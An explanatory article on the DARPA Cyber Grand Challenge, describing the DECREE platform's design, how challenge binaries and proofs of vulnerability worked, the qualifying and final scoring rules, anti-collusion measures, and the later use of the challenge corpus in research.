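# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge: the DECREE platform and the scoring rules

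## The contest and the DECREE operating environment

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in other programs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced it in October 2013 and held the final in August 2016. DARPA modeled it on capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of security experts receive unfamiliar software with hidden weaknesses, work out what it does, repair their own running copies and attack their opponents' copies. The longest-running annual contest of this kind is held at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas.

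DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) explain that the Defense Department depended on commercial software, and that analysts had to find each new flaw and write each repair by hand, often over weeks or months. DARPA wanted to automate this work. Every competitor had to build a cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic system for finding, proving and repairing software flaws, and the rules barred human help in any of that reasoning. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), operators could restart a crashed server or fix a plain bug in their own code during the qualifying event, but they could not make changes based on anyone's study of the contest's programs. For the final, DARPA required full autonomy in every round.

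The qualifying event was a 24-hour remote round in June 2015, with more than 100 challenges to analyse. Seven systems competed in the final event, a live tournament on 4 August 2016 with a first prize of $2 million. Both events used challenge binaries, which are compiled network services written for the contest, each with at least one hidden flaw. One or more binaries make up a challenge set. A system could submit a replacement binary, a repaired version of the service, and a proof of vulnerability, an input or program that makes a flawed service misbehave in a way the referee can detect. To find out whether a repair had broken the service, the organisers sent service polls, which are automatic tests that make a legitimate request and check the answer.

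### A specification with seven system calls

All these programs ran on DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, which DARPA (2014) released as open source on 3 June 2014. DECREE is a specification that defines the format of a program file, how the program starts and which operating system services it may use. DARPA also published a reference implementation on top of Linux, which people often call DECREE too. When a competitor reported a way of mapping memory that Linux does not count as consumed, DARPA replied that "DECREE is not Linux" and that its implementations did not support the trick. There was no official kernel for the final. DARPA committed only to the interface and kept the right to patch the underlying system up to and during the event.

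DARPA chose a 32-bit Intel x86 processor so that as many people as possible could take part. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* explains that program files have their own format, the CGC Executable Format. LegitBS organised the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest at the time and had put two DECREE challenges into its 2015 qualifiers. Every binary is statically linked, so it contains all the code it needs and loads no library when it starts. There is no standard C library. Challenge authors could write their own versions of the usual routines or use those DARPA supplied. When a competitor asked whether the challenges would settle on one replacement library that analysis could rely on, DARPA said no. This made analysis harder, because a tool on an ordinary system can often recognise a standard copying routine by its name and skip the details, whereas in a challenge binary the same routine is unlabelled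 machine code.

DECREE's interface to the operating system is much simpler than an ordinary platform's. A program can reach the network or obtain memory only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. LegitBS's *CGCABI*, the manual page for the binary interface, lists seven system calls. The table summarizes LegitBS's pages on the individual calls: *_terminate*, *transmit*, *receive*, *fdwait*, *allocate*, *deallocate* and *random*. A "descriptor" is a number that stands for an open channel, such as a network connection.

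| Number | Call | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_terminate` | Ends the process, closes its descriptors and reports its exit status to the scoring system |
| 2 | `transmit` | Writes up to a given number of bytes to a descriptor |
| 3 | `receive` | Reads up to a given number of bytes from a descriptor |
| 4 | `fdwait` | Waits until one of several descriptors is ready, or until a timeout passes |
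| 5 | `allocate` | Provides new zero-filled memory in pages of 4 KB, executable if the program asks for that |
| 6 | `deallocate` | Releases pages of memory |
| 7 | `random` | Fills a buffer with random bytes |

To make a call, a program puts the number into the register `eax` and the arguments into `ebx`, `ecx`, `edx`, `esi`, `edi` and `ebp`, in that order, as far as the call needs them. It then executes the instruction `int 0x80`, which passes control to the kernel. Sending five bytes to the client looks like this:

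```
mov eax, 2        ; the number of transmit
mov ebx, 1        ; descriptor 1, standard output
mov ecx, message  ; address of the bytes
mov edx, 5        ; how many to send
mov esi, sent     ; where to store the number actually sent
int 0x80
```

After the call, `eax` holds zero if it succeeded and an error code if it failed. Any other result, in this case the number of bytes sent, is written to an address the program supplied. 32-bit Linux uses the same instruction and passes the system call number in the same register, but there the number 2 means `fork`, a request to duplicate the running process. The similarity makes DECREE easy to build on Linux, but it doesn't allow DECREE programs to run there.

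### What the missing parts save

The benefit of such a small interface is clearest in symbolic execution, one of the competitors' main techniques. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values and, at each branch, records the condition the input must meet for the program to go that way. A solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions on the path to a possible bug, such as a write past the end of a buffer.

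The method has difficulty with system calls because they hand control to the kernel. Unless the tool also analyses the kernel, somebody must write a model of what each call does to the program's memory and registers. The analysis stops if a model is missing, and a wrong model produces inputs that fail against the real program. DECREE needs only a few short models. `receive` fills the buffer with new unknowns, `allocate` adds a region of zeros, and `transmit` changes nothing in the program's memory except the count of bytes sent. Linux has hundreds of calls, and some behave quite differently depending on their arguments and the device behind the descriptor.

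DECREE also omits several features that make programs harder for a tool to analyze. One is signal handling. A signal is a notice with which the kernel interrupts a process. A Linux program can install a handler for signals, and control may then jump to the handler between almost any two instructions. A DECREE process that receives a signal dies, except that a broken connection only makes the system call return an error. A tool can therefore follow the code in order, and a program cannot catch its own crash and hide it from the referee. DECREE also has no threads, so each process runs a single sequence of instructions and the tool has no interleavings to explore. Processes share no memory, so a stored value changes only when the program itself, or a system call it makes, changes it.

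Other omissions limit how data can reach a program. A program cannot open files, so the tool does not need to simulate a file system. The program starts without command-line arguments or environment variables, and its stack is filled with zeros. It cannot open its own connections, so the tool does not need to simulate a server at the other end. This restriction also kept a replacement binary from contacting the cyber reasoning system that had made it. Almost all outside data therefore reaches a program through `receive`. The only other sources are `random` and, in the final, a page of secret bytes in memory.

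In a challenge binary, the instructions that read the processor's clock and performance counters have undefined behaviour, as does `rdrand`, the processor's random number instruction. On ordinary systems, a program can read the clock, detect that a debugger is slowing it down and behave differently. A DECREE program has only the timeout of `fdwait`, which is a poor way to measure time.

### One connection from start to finish

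DECREE starts a new instance of the challenge binary for each client that connects, much as the old Unix program inetd does for ordinary services. The instance's general registers hold fixed values, nearly all of them zero, and its stack begins at the fixed address 0xbaaaaffc. The channel to the client must already be open, because none of the seven system calls can open it. The service waits with `fdwait` or goes straight to `receive`, processes the request, answers with `transmit`, and repeats this until the client disconnects or the service calls `_terminate`. In the final, the framework also stopped any instance after 15 seconds. When the connection ends, the framework destroys the instance and its memory.

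In DECREE, nothing passed from one connection to the next through memory, network or storage, so an attack had to succeed within one connection from a clean start. A referee could therefore replay an attack without first reconstructing the service's history. The design also excluded a class of realistic flaws, such as those in which one visitor stores data that later harms another.

When a challenge has several binaries, the framework launches each one as a separate process and connects the processes with descriptors before any of them runs. The processes communicate through the same `receive` and `transmit` calls that serve the client, and the challenge author decides how they use the connections. DARPA introduced this arrangement to cover a wide range of flaws, including concurrency flaws, which a single process without threads could hardly exhibit. It also brings back some of the difficulty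 that the rest of the design removes. If the flaw is in the second process, a cyber reasoning system has to work out which bytes from the network will make the first process send the message that triggers it, and the order in which messages arrive may matter too. In the qualifying event, a crash in any one of the processes was enough for a proof.

### Why DARPA built its own platform

Easier analysis was as much a by-product of DECREE's design as a goal. In its June 2014 announcement, DARPA stressed safety and said DECREE would run small, isolated samples "incompatible with any other software in the world". An attack on a challenge binary doesn't work on any software people depend on, so DARPA could publish flawed programs together with working attacks on them. This protection covers only the samples, because a cyber reasoning system's techniques carry over to real software once someone supplies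 models for the real system calls.

A second reason was to keep teams from building years of human knowledge about HTTP or another known protocol into their entries. DARPA therefore prohibited real protocols in the challenges and required each system to derive the protocol from the binary during the event. To help, DARPA gave competitors in the qualifying event network recordings of polls for some of the services, without promising that the recordings were complete. In the final, each system had a live view of the traffic to its own host. Restrictions on shared code served the same purpose. The firms that wrote the challenges for the final could not share code with each other, and authors within a firm could reuse only general library functions that were new to the competitors.

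DARPA also needed repeatable runs. According to LegitBS, a challenge binary that starts from the same conditions and receives the same input should execute the same instructions, make the same memory accesses and produce the same output every time, and DECREE gave up files to make this possible. To keep randomness from interfering, DECREE used identical seeds for its random number generator when it tested different competitors with the same poll. A replacement binary could still call `random` for its own defence, after which the service would draw different numbers from the sequence than an opponent's copy. The organisers therefore forbade challenge authors to let `random` control a program's flow, which made the divergence matter less. Repeatability is a large gain for an evaluation that compares seven repairs of one service, since any difference in results has to come from the repairs or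 from measurement noise.

### What the authors of challenges had to deliver

In slides from November 2013, Mike Walker, the DARPA manager in charge of the contest, noted that whether a program is correct and secure is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every program. The referee therefore needed another way to name a winner. Walker proposed consensus evaluation, which uses each competitor's work to test the others'. The referee also needed some fixed reference points, which the programs' authors supplied.

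*Submitting a Challenge Binary*, LegitBS's guide for the final, requires a network service that performs some plausible task, such as file transfer or remote login, and is too complex for anyone to test all its inputs. The service must contain at least one hidden flaw that an attacker can reach from the network. The emphasis was on memory corruption, where an input makes the program read or write outside the memory intended for it. DARPA offered 39 entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses as a starting point, including buffer overflows, integer overflows and the use of memory after its release. For each planted flaw, the author supplied at least one proof of vulnerability (the reference proof) and a patch that defeated it. The patch was marked in the source code so that the organisers could build the service with or without the flaw. Authors also rated each flaw as easy, medium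 or hard to discover, to prove and to fix. The collection was meant to range in difficulty from challenging to beyond the state of the art.

For the final, every author also had to write a generator that could produce at least one million distinct service polls. DARPA no longer accepted polls written by hand. The generator had to compute the right answers with its own logic, without running the challenge binary, and the author could hold back some kinds of request until later in the event. Competitors saw each poll when the organisers used it, so with a small fixed set, a system could have produced a "repair" that answered the known requests and dropped everything else. With a million polls and new kinds appearing during play, such a repair would probably have failed later polls.

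Before accepting a challenge, the organisers ran the polls and proofs against both the flawed and the patched version, tried existing analysis tools on it and checked it for reused code. These checks confirm that the planted flaw is real and that the patch removes it, but they cannot rule out a second flaw that the author introduced by accident.

### The cost, and the later life of the corpus

The isolation that made the samples safe also cut them off from most of the tools researchers already had. Anyone who wanted to try a bug-finder on a challenge binary first had to install DECREE and adapt the tool to it. Trail of Bits, a security company that had entered the contest with DARPA funding, thought this a waste. *Your tool works better than mine?*, which it published in August 2016, called the challenges perhaps the most useful product of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and the company released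 versions for Linux, Mac OS X and Windows. Two interns, Kareem El-Faramawi and Loren Maggiore, ported them. After several attempts, they found a fairly simple solution. They compiled each part without the standard header files, implemented the seven DECREE calls with native equivalents, and made small fixes for other compilers. This kind of port needs the source code, which DARPA had published.

Trail of Bits valued the corpus because each program came with functionality tests, known triggers for its flaws and a patch, and because the programs were games, content management systems and image processors instead of snippets. Its "very high confidence" that all the bugs in them were known was too strong. A competitor had pointed out that some challenges in the first rehearsal for the qualifying event contained flaws that no reference proof covered, and DARPA did not dispute it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's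 *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a free research archive of both events' challenges, submissions and scores, also records that the competing systems fixed unintended flaws as well as intended ones. The list of planted flaws works well for measuring what a tool misses but is much less reliable for counting false alarms, because a report that matches nothing on the list may still be correct.

Walker's slides described the intended balance as "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". The skills do seem authentic, since a system had to understand compiled code without its source, find an input that reached a flaw deep inside a service, and repair the flaw without breaking the rest. Unlike DECREE services, however, real services keep files, run threads, load shared libraries and retain data from earlier connections. They also tend to run with protections that DECREE lacked. Its stack was executable and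 sat at a fixed address, so code that an attacker placed there could run. A good result on the corpus is therefore decent evidence that a system can reason about machine code, but rather weak evidence that it can find flaws in, say, a Windows service.

Researchers still draw on the corpus, though more as earlier work to build on than as a current benchmark. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, cites the Lincoln Laboratory archive and covers Driller, a 2016 tool that switches to symbolic execution when fuzzing (running a program on many mutated inputs) gets stuck. Driller's developers tested it on 126 of the contest's binaries. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites Rowan Hart's 2023 repackaging of the challenges. In automatic repair, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) mentions the contest as a forerunner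 but takes its test cases from DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, where systems work on the source code of large, real programs.

Work on compiled code has also moved to real targets, including the commercial software that DARPA's rules had named as the problem. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tests AI agents on Windows components, with 40 cases in which an agent must write and run an attack against a live service on Windows 11. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) targets the Windows kernel, and its set-up achieves much of what DECREE was for by other means. Each run starts from disposable copies of one Windows image, so nothing carries over to the next. The virtual machines have no access to outside networks, and a separate program that the agent cannot access logs every crash.

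## How the qualifying event was scored

The qualifying event approximated a single round of the later tournament. Every system received the same challenges, studied them for 24 hours and could return one replacement binary and one proof of vulnerability for each. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules* how the organisers turned these submissions into a ranking. They designed the scoring at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Naval Postgraduate School with four aims.

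The designers held that the scoring had to be fair, meaning that it should not favour any method of finding or repairing flaws, though it could penalise a property of the finished repair, such as heavy memory use. It had to resist collusion, so that teams would put their effort into network defence instead of defeating the scoring. It should reproduce the pressures that security products face, because the designers hoped that industry would adopt the prototypes. It also had to run automatically, since there would be too many submissions for experts to judge by hand.

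### Why the terms are multiplied

The designers settled on a product of three terms for each challenge and added up the results:

```
challenge score = availability x security x evaluation
total score     = sum of all challenge scores
```

The score is the product of availability, security and evaluation. Availability measures whether the repaired service still works and how much slower or larger it has become. Security measures how well it withstands attacks, and evaluation rewards a system for proving a flaw in the original. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure but scores zero for availability, so its total is also zero. If the terms were added, a system could earn full marks for security by submitting such programs.

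Price and colleagues multiplied the scores for availability, security and evaluation to signal that all parts of the contest were equally important, but the ranges they chose weighted the parts unequally. Availability ran from 0 to 1, security was either 0 or a number between 1 and 2, and evaluation was 1 or 2. A system that broke the service or failed to repair it therefore scored zero, while a system that proved no flaw lost only half. Because the scores were multiplied, a repair that slowed the service also reduced the reward for finding a flaw.

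### Availability

Availability is the lower of two scores, one for retained functionality and one for performance. The functionality score depends on the share of service polls that the replacement binary passes. DARPA promised at least 1,000 polls per replacement, each run on its own connection and scored as pass or fail.

Performance depends on three overheads, for which DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the formulas. Here "repair" is the replacement binary and "baseline" is the version the organisers compared it with:

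```
time overhead   = CPU time of repair / CPU time of baseline - 1
memory overhead = 0.5 x (ratio of peak memory + ratio of page faults) - 1
file overhead   = file size of repair / file size of baseline - 1

worst overhead  = largest of: time, memory, 0.25 x file
```

Peak memory is the most physical memory the process holds at any moment. The page faults in the formula are minor faults, which occur when a program touches a page the kernel can supply without reading from disk. Both quantities grow in whole pages. Time and memory are totals over all the polls and, if a challenge has several binaries, over all the binaries.

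Only the worst of the three overheads counted, so a team gained nothing by improving the other two. An overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty. Above that, the performance score fell faster than linearly and reached zero at 100%. Because file size had a quarter of the weight, a file could grow by 40% without penalty, and the score fell to zero only when the file reached five times the baseline's size. Functionality was scored on a similar curve. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the overview of the archive the firm curates for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that a repair that lost half its functionality lost more than half the score. Price and colleagues chose these curves to separate the better teams from one another.

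The baseline was the challenge author's own patched version. *House Rules* describes the 10% grace as relative to the original binary, but DARPA told competitors in May 2015 that it compared their work with a human expert's successful repair. If a correct fix needs an extra check that slows the expert's version by 3%, that slowdown doesn't count against a system that adds the same check.

DARPA measured CPU time by counting only the time a program spent on its own instructions. Its sensor stopped the clock when the program entered the kernel and restarted it on return. The ordinary Linux clock is less exact at this transition and counts some of the kernel's time as the program's. Competitors' measurements could therefore differ from the official ones for services that made many system calls, especially calls to `random`. DARPA added a better estimator to DECREE in March 2015. In 100 test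 runs on the challenges of the first rehearsal, the estimator's time overheads differed from the official ones by 0.5% on average. DARPA kept the official measuring code secret because it knew of no way to guarantee the code's integrity once competitors could study it.

### Security and evaluation

A proof of vulnerability in the qualifying event was an input that made the service crash with a memory fault or an illegal instruction. This was easier than taking control of the program. DARPA warned competitors that a defence which only stopped an attacker's code from running would not necessarily raise the security score, because the service might still crash. A good repair had to handle the bad input or end the process cleanly.

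The security term combines two kinds of proof:

```
security = 0                                 if the repair stops no reference PoV
security = 1 + (reference + consensus) / 2   otherwise
```

"Reference" is the share of the author's proofs that no longer work against the repair. "Consensus" is 1 if no competitor's proof works against the repair and 0 otherwise. According to Lunge Technology's *Qualifier Challenge* page, ForAllSecure, a later finalist, stopped half the reference proofs and passed the consensus test on one challenge, a service code-named CROMU_00009. Its security score was therefore 1 + (0.5 + 1)/2, or 1.75.

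The evaluation score was 2 if the system's own proof of vulnerability worked against the original binary and 1 if it did not. DARPA also ran each working proof against every team's repair of that challenge, and a single success against a repair lowered that team's otherwise perfect security score from 2 to 1.5.

The condition that sets security to zero was not in the draft that DARPA opened to public comment until February 2014. Under the draft, a system could have returned the flawed program unchanged, attached a working proof and scored 1 x 1 x 2 = 2. A perfect repair without a proof would have earned the same. The final rules of March 2014 reduced the first of these to nothing. Price and colleagues count the change among several they made to discourage strategies that scored well without advancing automated defence. They describe four idealised competitors to show how the finished rules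 worked:

| System | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: perfect repair and a working proof | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defence only: perfect repair, no proof | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Offence only: working proof, no repair | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Does nothing: returns the original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An untouched program scored zero, so a system risked nothing by hardening one in which it had found no flaw. Even a clumsy general defence could earn points if it stopped one reference proof. In the final, by contrast, an untouched service earned points.

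### One repair, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a repair makes the file 30% larger than the author's patched version and uses 8% more CPU time and 12% more memory. Only a quarter of the file's growth counts, or 7.5%, so the worst overhead is the 12% for memory, two percentage points above the grace allowance. If the curve converts this into a performance score of 0.92 and the repair passes every poll, functionality is 1 and availability is the lower of the two, 0.92.

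Suppose also that the repair stops one of two reference proofs and that no competitor's proof works against it, which makes security 1.75. The system's own proof works against the original, so evaluation is 2:

```
0.92 x 1.75 x 2 = 3.22
```

A smaller file or a faster program would not change this score. Cutting the memory overhead to 10% would raise it to 3.5, and stopping the second reference proof instead would raise it to 3.68.

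### Guarding against sham teams

Anyone eligible could enter the qualifying event over the internet, and the designers worried that one team might register several others as "sock puppets". DARPA required teams to be wholly separate, sharing no members, unique technology or financial interest, and it also wanted a scoring formula that would give cheats little to gain. It modelled attacks on the scoring and published four of them.

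In "PoV stuffing", a system that has found one buffer overflow submits thousands of proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), each overflowing the same buffer with different contents. If every proof earned credit, one flaw would count thousands of times. Scoring was automatic, and deciding which proofs show different flaws would take human judgement. DARPA therefore scored only one proof per challenge from each system, and it did not weight a repair's security by the number of proofs it withstood.

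In the "sock puppet crash dummies" attack, the puppet teams plant flaws in their replacement binaries that only someone with a secret key can trigger, and the rogue team then "discovers" these flaws and proves them. DARPA made this worthless by basing the evaluation term on the original binary alone, so a proof earned nothing extra for also breaking rivals' replacement binaries.

In "reference collusion", the puppets submit proofs only for flaws that the rogue team has already repaired. This would help the rogue team if DARPA added competitors' proofs to the reference list, as one competitor suggested, because the team could then choose the flaws that dominated everyone's security score. DARPA limited the list to the authors' proofs.

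In the fourth and subtler attack, "consensus collusion", the puppets put a key into otherwise valid proofs, and the rogue team's repair blocks any input that contains the key without fixing the flaw. If security rose with the number of proofs a repair stopped, the rogue team could raise its score without limit. DARPA made the consensus part all or nothing, so a single proof without the key from an honest team reduces it to zero. The repair also has to stop at least one reference proof to score at all. These rules seem to limit the attack but not eliminate it. If no honest team finds the flaw, the puppets' proofs can still take the consensus point from rivals who have not fixed it, while the rogue team keeps its own. The advantage is at most half a point in the security term.

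The measure against reference collusion could also hurt honest teams. The competitor who had noticed that some flaws in the first rehearsal lacked a reference proof complained that repairing one could improve only the consensus part of the score. A system that repaired only such a flaw would have received zero. DARPA changed its procedures after that rehearsal, and the ranking of the second rehearsal included no such flaws.

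### A dispute about small programs

Less than two weeks before the event, a competitor asked DARPA to relax the limits on file size and memory and to measure memory differently. The challenge binaries were small and memory came in whole pages, so even a modest addition could look like a large percentage increase.

DARPA refused to change its scoring curve, which it had opened to comment early in 2014. It replied that a human expert had already repaired each program, so a successful defence was known to exist, and that repair served as the yardstick. Some other contests disqualified defences with more than 5% overhead, whereas DARPA's curve lowered the score gradually. DARPA also said that human experts had traditionally been good at using few memory pages.

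This reply shows that a repair with little overhead was possible, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about proportion. An expert who knows where the flaw is can often fix it with a few instructions in a page the program already uses, but an automatic system that adds checks throughout a program needs more space. How much this mattered depended on the service. In the sample log in DARPA's scoring guide, one poll causes 834 page faults, so one more page would add about 0.1%. In a service that used only ten pages, one more would use up the whole 10% grace. Price and colleagues later conceded that in some services a single extra page might drive the availability score to zero.

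### The result, and Trail of Bits in ninth place

On 3 June 2015 the systems received 131 challenges. DARPA (2015) said this was more than any earlier capture-the-flag contest had set, and that human experts typically get about ten programs and 48 hours. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), 28 teams took part and found flaws in more than 99 of the 131.

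Five challenges were diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking. To prove that it had chosen them in advance, DARPA published an encrypted list before the event and the key afterwards. One of the five is YAN01_00007, a password store in which every password must solve an equation between cubes. According to its author's notes, on Lunge Technology's *Qualifier Challenge* page, it was partly meant to help teams test how well their systems worked with a solver. Lunge Technology lists this program and at least three of the others among the qualifying challenges, with each team's score. DARPA had also described the excluded programs as part of the event's corpus. The five are therefore almost certainly among the 131, which leaves 126 for the ranking.

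The top seven teams advanced. The security company Trail of Bits came ninth with a total score of 21.36, although its system had found flaws in 65 programs and repaired 94. The company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) ranks it second for flaws found and fourth for the security of its repairs.

By a rough calculation, Trail of Bits lost at least four fifths of its points on availability. Each of the 94 repairs earned more than 1 for security. Even if all five diagnostic programs are among both the 94 and the 65, at least 23 of the ranked programs must have had both a repair and a working proof, which doubled their scores. With perfect availability, the total would have been above 110. On CROMU_00009, for example, the company stopped every reference proof and passed the consensus test, yet scored 0.16 out of a possible 4.

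Some of this was lost functionality. Of the 94 repaired programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 no longer worked. Trail of Bits still ranked fifth among the top ten for fully working repairs, but last for performance. Its system translated each program from machine code into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate language that compilers use, inserted checks and turned the result back into machine code. The checks ended the program gracefully when it attempted an invalid memory access. The system could have placed checks only around the flaws it had found, but Trail of Bits chose to check every access the system could not prove safe. This also repaired flaws the system had never found, but slowed the programs somewhat more.

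Trail of Bits optimised for the wrong overhead. In its own tests, even the slowest of its patching methods had a median overhead of 33% for CPU time, against 69% for memory. Only the worst overhead counts, so it made sense to save memory even if that took more CPU time. But the official figures were 76% for CPU time and 28% for memory. By Trail of Bits' own measurements, its system would have scored 106 points and finished second.

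Trail of Bits pointed out that DARPA had kept the measuring tools secret. Price and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They had let teams infer the metrics from rehearsals when they could have stated that they would count CPU cycles in user space, and some competitors modelled performance wrongly as a result. Secrecy probably doesn't fully explain why Trail of Bits' patched programs were slow, though, because DARPA's public estimator had closely matched the official time measurements. There were also two rehearsals with official scoring, in December 2014 and April 2015, and the company did not have its patching fully working until after the second. It admitted that it had chosen its priorities poorly, but maintained that the slowness was not a fundamental fault of its method and that it would have fixed the problem had it known. That is plausible for the slowdown it had deliberately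 accepted to save memory, but less certain for the slowdown caused by translation, which every repaired program had to go through.

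## How the final event was played and scored

In the final, seven systems attacked and repaired live services at the same time, and the referee scored every service in every round. In the earlier qualifying event, DARPA had tested repairs only after the systems finished their work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive records 96 rounds between 16:00:45 UTC on 4 August 2016 and 01:13:17 UTC on 5 August. DARPA had set a minimum of 240 seconds for a round and 30 seconds for the unscored break after it. On average, a round and its break took about 5 minutes and 45 seconds.

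DARPA used 82 challenge sets, with at most 30 active at once. It planned to field each set for at least ten rounds. It withdrew sets without warning the systems and never brought them back. According to Yan's *Challenge Information*, YAN01_00015, a text game about helping a trapped character called Bob escape, ran from round 56 to round 70.

Each system defended one host, a machine that ran its team's copy of every active service. The system could replace the services and filter their traffic, but DARPA's rules barred it from changing the host's operating system or hardware. DARPA also hid the sender of every connection, so a system could tell the referee's polls from its rivals' traffic only by their contents. If it blocked too much, it failed polls.

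Each system uploaded its moves to the organisers' machines, which carried them out, and the systems never connected to each other directly. Thompson and Vidas (2018), in *CGC Monitor*, call this a brokered game. Each team had one machine that sent polls, one that launched opponents' proofs of vulnerability, a filter device and a defended host. Polls and attacks passed through the filter device to reach the host. Two cables ran to each system, one for exchanging files and results with the referee and one for receiving a copy of the traffic.

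DARPA also wanted to be able to repeat the match without letting anyone control its random numbers, which set the polling schedule among other things. It derived them all from one master seed, which combined a phrase from DARPA with one from each of the seven teams. On 10 June 2016, DARPA published a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of its secret phrase and gave the teams a week to send theirs. Shellphish, for example, sent "Shell we play a game?" Because DARPA had published the hash, it could not change its phrase to suit the teams' phrases, and the teams did not know DARPA's phrase when they chose their own.

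### A repair's path through the rounds

A repair took two rounds to reach the defended host:

| Round | What happened |
|---|---|
| n | The system uploaded the repair while the old version stayed in service |
| n+1 | The referee inspected the repair and offered it to all opponents. The service was down and scored zero |
| n+2 | The repair went into service, open to polls and attacks |

A proof of vulnerability was faster. If a system uploaded one in round n, the referee launched it in round n+1.

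New challenges had a slightly different timetable. If a challenge first appeared in round 10, polls began at once and attacks could begin in round 11. Repairs that arrived in round 10 or 11 went to opponents in round 12 and began running in round 13. Every opponent was therefore still running the original program in round 11, so a system that found a working attack within one round could use it against all six.

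A new network filter followed the same schedule as a repair, and the system also lost a round by installing one. A system that needed both could lose one round instead of two by uploading them together. Lunge Technology's record shows that the finalists DeepRed and TECHx each replaced both the binary and the filter of the service CROMU_00094 in one round of the final. If a system uploaded several versions during a round, the referee used the last complete one. A system did not lose a round for uploading files identical to those already in service.

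Price and colleagues wanted the zero score to reflect how damaging downtime is in practice, and to discourage teams from constantly replacing services as a form of defence. Suppose opponents hit a service in every round, and it scores 1 each time. A perfect repair scores 0 in the round of downtime and 2 in every round after that, so its total draws level after one round back in service and is ahead after the second. If nobody attacks the service, it scores 2 per round without a repair, and the repair loses 2 points that it never recovers. Whether early repair raised a team's total therefore depended on how many flaws the opponents could prove.

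### Why opponents saw every repair

Under consensus evaluation, every opponent in the final could download a repair or filter and study it for a round before it went into service. DARPA invoked "Shannon's Maxim", the mathematician Claude Shannon's principle that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. A repair that works only until someone examines it is of little use in commercial software, because attackers can get the patch as easily as customers can. Price and colleagues also hoped that opponents would find flaws that a repair had introduced by accident.

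Because repairs were published, an opponent could compare one with the original program to learn where the flaw was, then attack teams that had not yet fixed it. A published filter could reveal much the same information, since it might contain the pattern it was meant to block. One competitor worried that rivals would copy parts of its replacement binaries into their own and asked whether this could happen, and DARPA confirmed that it could.

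### Checking the submissions

DARPA's own machines ran the programs that competitors uploaded, so a team could have tried to win by attacking those machines. Thompson and Vidas put the money at stake at a little under $7 million. They describe the main safeguard, the CGC Monitor, which ran the repairs, proofs and filters in a simulated copy of the whole competition infrastructure, spread over 32 blade servers. The monitoring code ran outside the simulated machines, where submissions could not reach it. It checked for changes to the kernel's memory tables, for processes that gave themselves another user's privileges, and for return instructions with no matching call, a sign that an attacker is stringing together fragments of existing code.

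The monitor detected no attempt to subvert the infrastructure. This is good evidence against an attack through the operating system, but weaker evidence against physical attacks, because a simulated machine probably would not reproduce them. DARPA had listed one such attack, Rowhammer, among the threats. It flips bits in real memory chips.

### Two ways to prove a flaw

A plain crash had been enough in qualifying, but it earned no points in the final. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* (CFE is the final event) defines two types of proof, a controlled crash and a memory disclosure.

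The controlled crash, or Type 1, stands in for an attack that runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The proof is a small DECREE program. It first specifies to the referee which bits it will control, which must include at least 20 of the 32 bits of the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and at least 20 bits of one general-purpose register. The referee replies with the values those bits must take. The proof must then send the service input that makes it crash with those values in the two registers. With 40 bits to match, an uncontrolled crash has about a one in a trillion chance of succeeding by luck.

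The memory disclosure proof, or Type 2, represented the theft of data. Every service in the final had a secret page of 4,096 pseudo-random bytes at the fixed address 0x4347C000, with new contents for each connection. The proof had to obtain any four consecutive bytes from this page and send them to the referee. A random guess had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching four consecutive bytes anywhere on the page.

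A team could not protect the page by blanking it. DARPA's guide for challenge authors encouraged them to have the service use the page's contents in its normal work, for instance as login credentials or the layout of a maze. The polling program had access to the contents and could check the service's answers, so a repair that corrupted the page would fail polls on such a service.

Under the stricter definition used in the final, a repair could protect the security score without removing the bug. For example, it could leave a buffer overflow in place but rearrange memory so that an attacker could no longer predict where execution would go. The service might still crash, but the crash lowered the security score only if the attacker controlled both registers. This hardening did less against memory disclosure, because an attacker who could read memory at will already knew the address of the page.

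DARPA had built special equipment to run proofs dependably in qualifying, but in the final, teams also had to make their own proofs reliable. Each attempt was limited to 15 seconds and 64 MB of memory, and could save nothing for the next. A system could choose a different proof for each opponent and launch it up to ten times per round at each of that opponent's services. One success per round was enough, so a proof that worked a fifth of the time would succeed in about 89% of rounds if launched ten times. The limit of ten kept teams from disabling a service by flooding it with traffic.

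### The network filters

A system could also defend a service by filtering its traffic. In December 2013, DARPA promised that filters would use a subset of the rule syntax of Snort, an open-source program that inspects network traffic for attacks. The specification it later published, *Using the Network Appliance*, instead describes a custom language "similar in nature" to Snort's. The filter program, cb-proxy, sat between the client and the service and worked on the stream of data, so rule writers did not have to deal with individual packets.

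Each rule is one of three types. A `block` rule stops all further communication on the connection, an `admit` rule lets the inspected data through, and an `alert` rule lets the data through and logs it. DARPA originally planned to send alerts back to the team's system, but during the March 2016 trials it stated in its *Event FAQ* that logging was not available on the final's infrastructure. This seems to have left `alert` with no advantage over `admit`.

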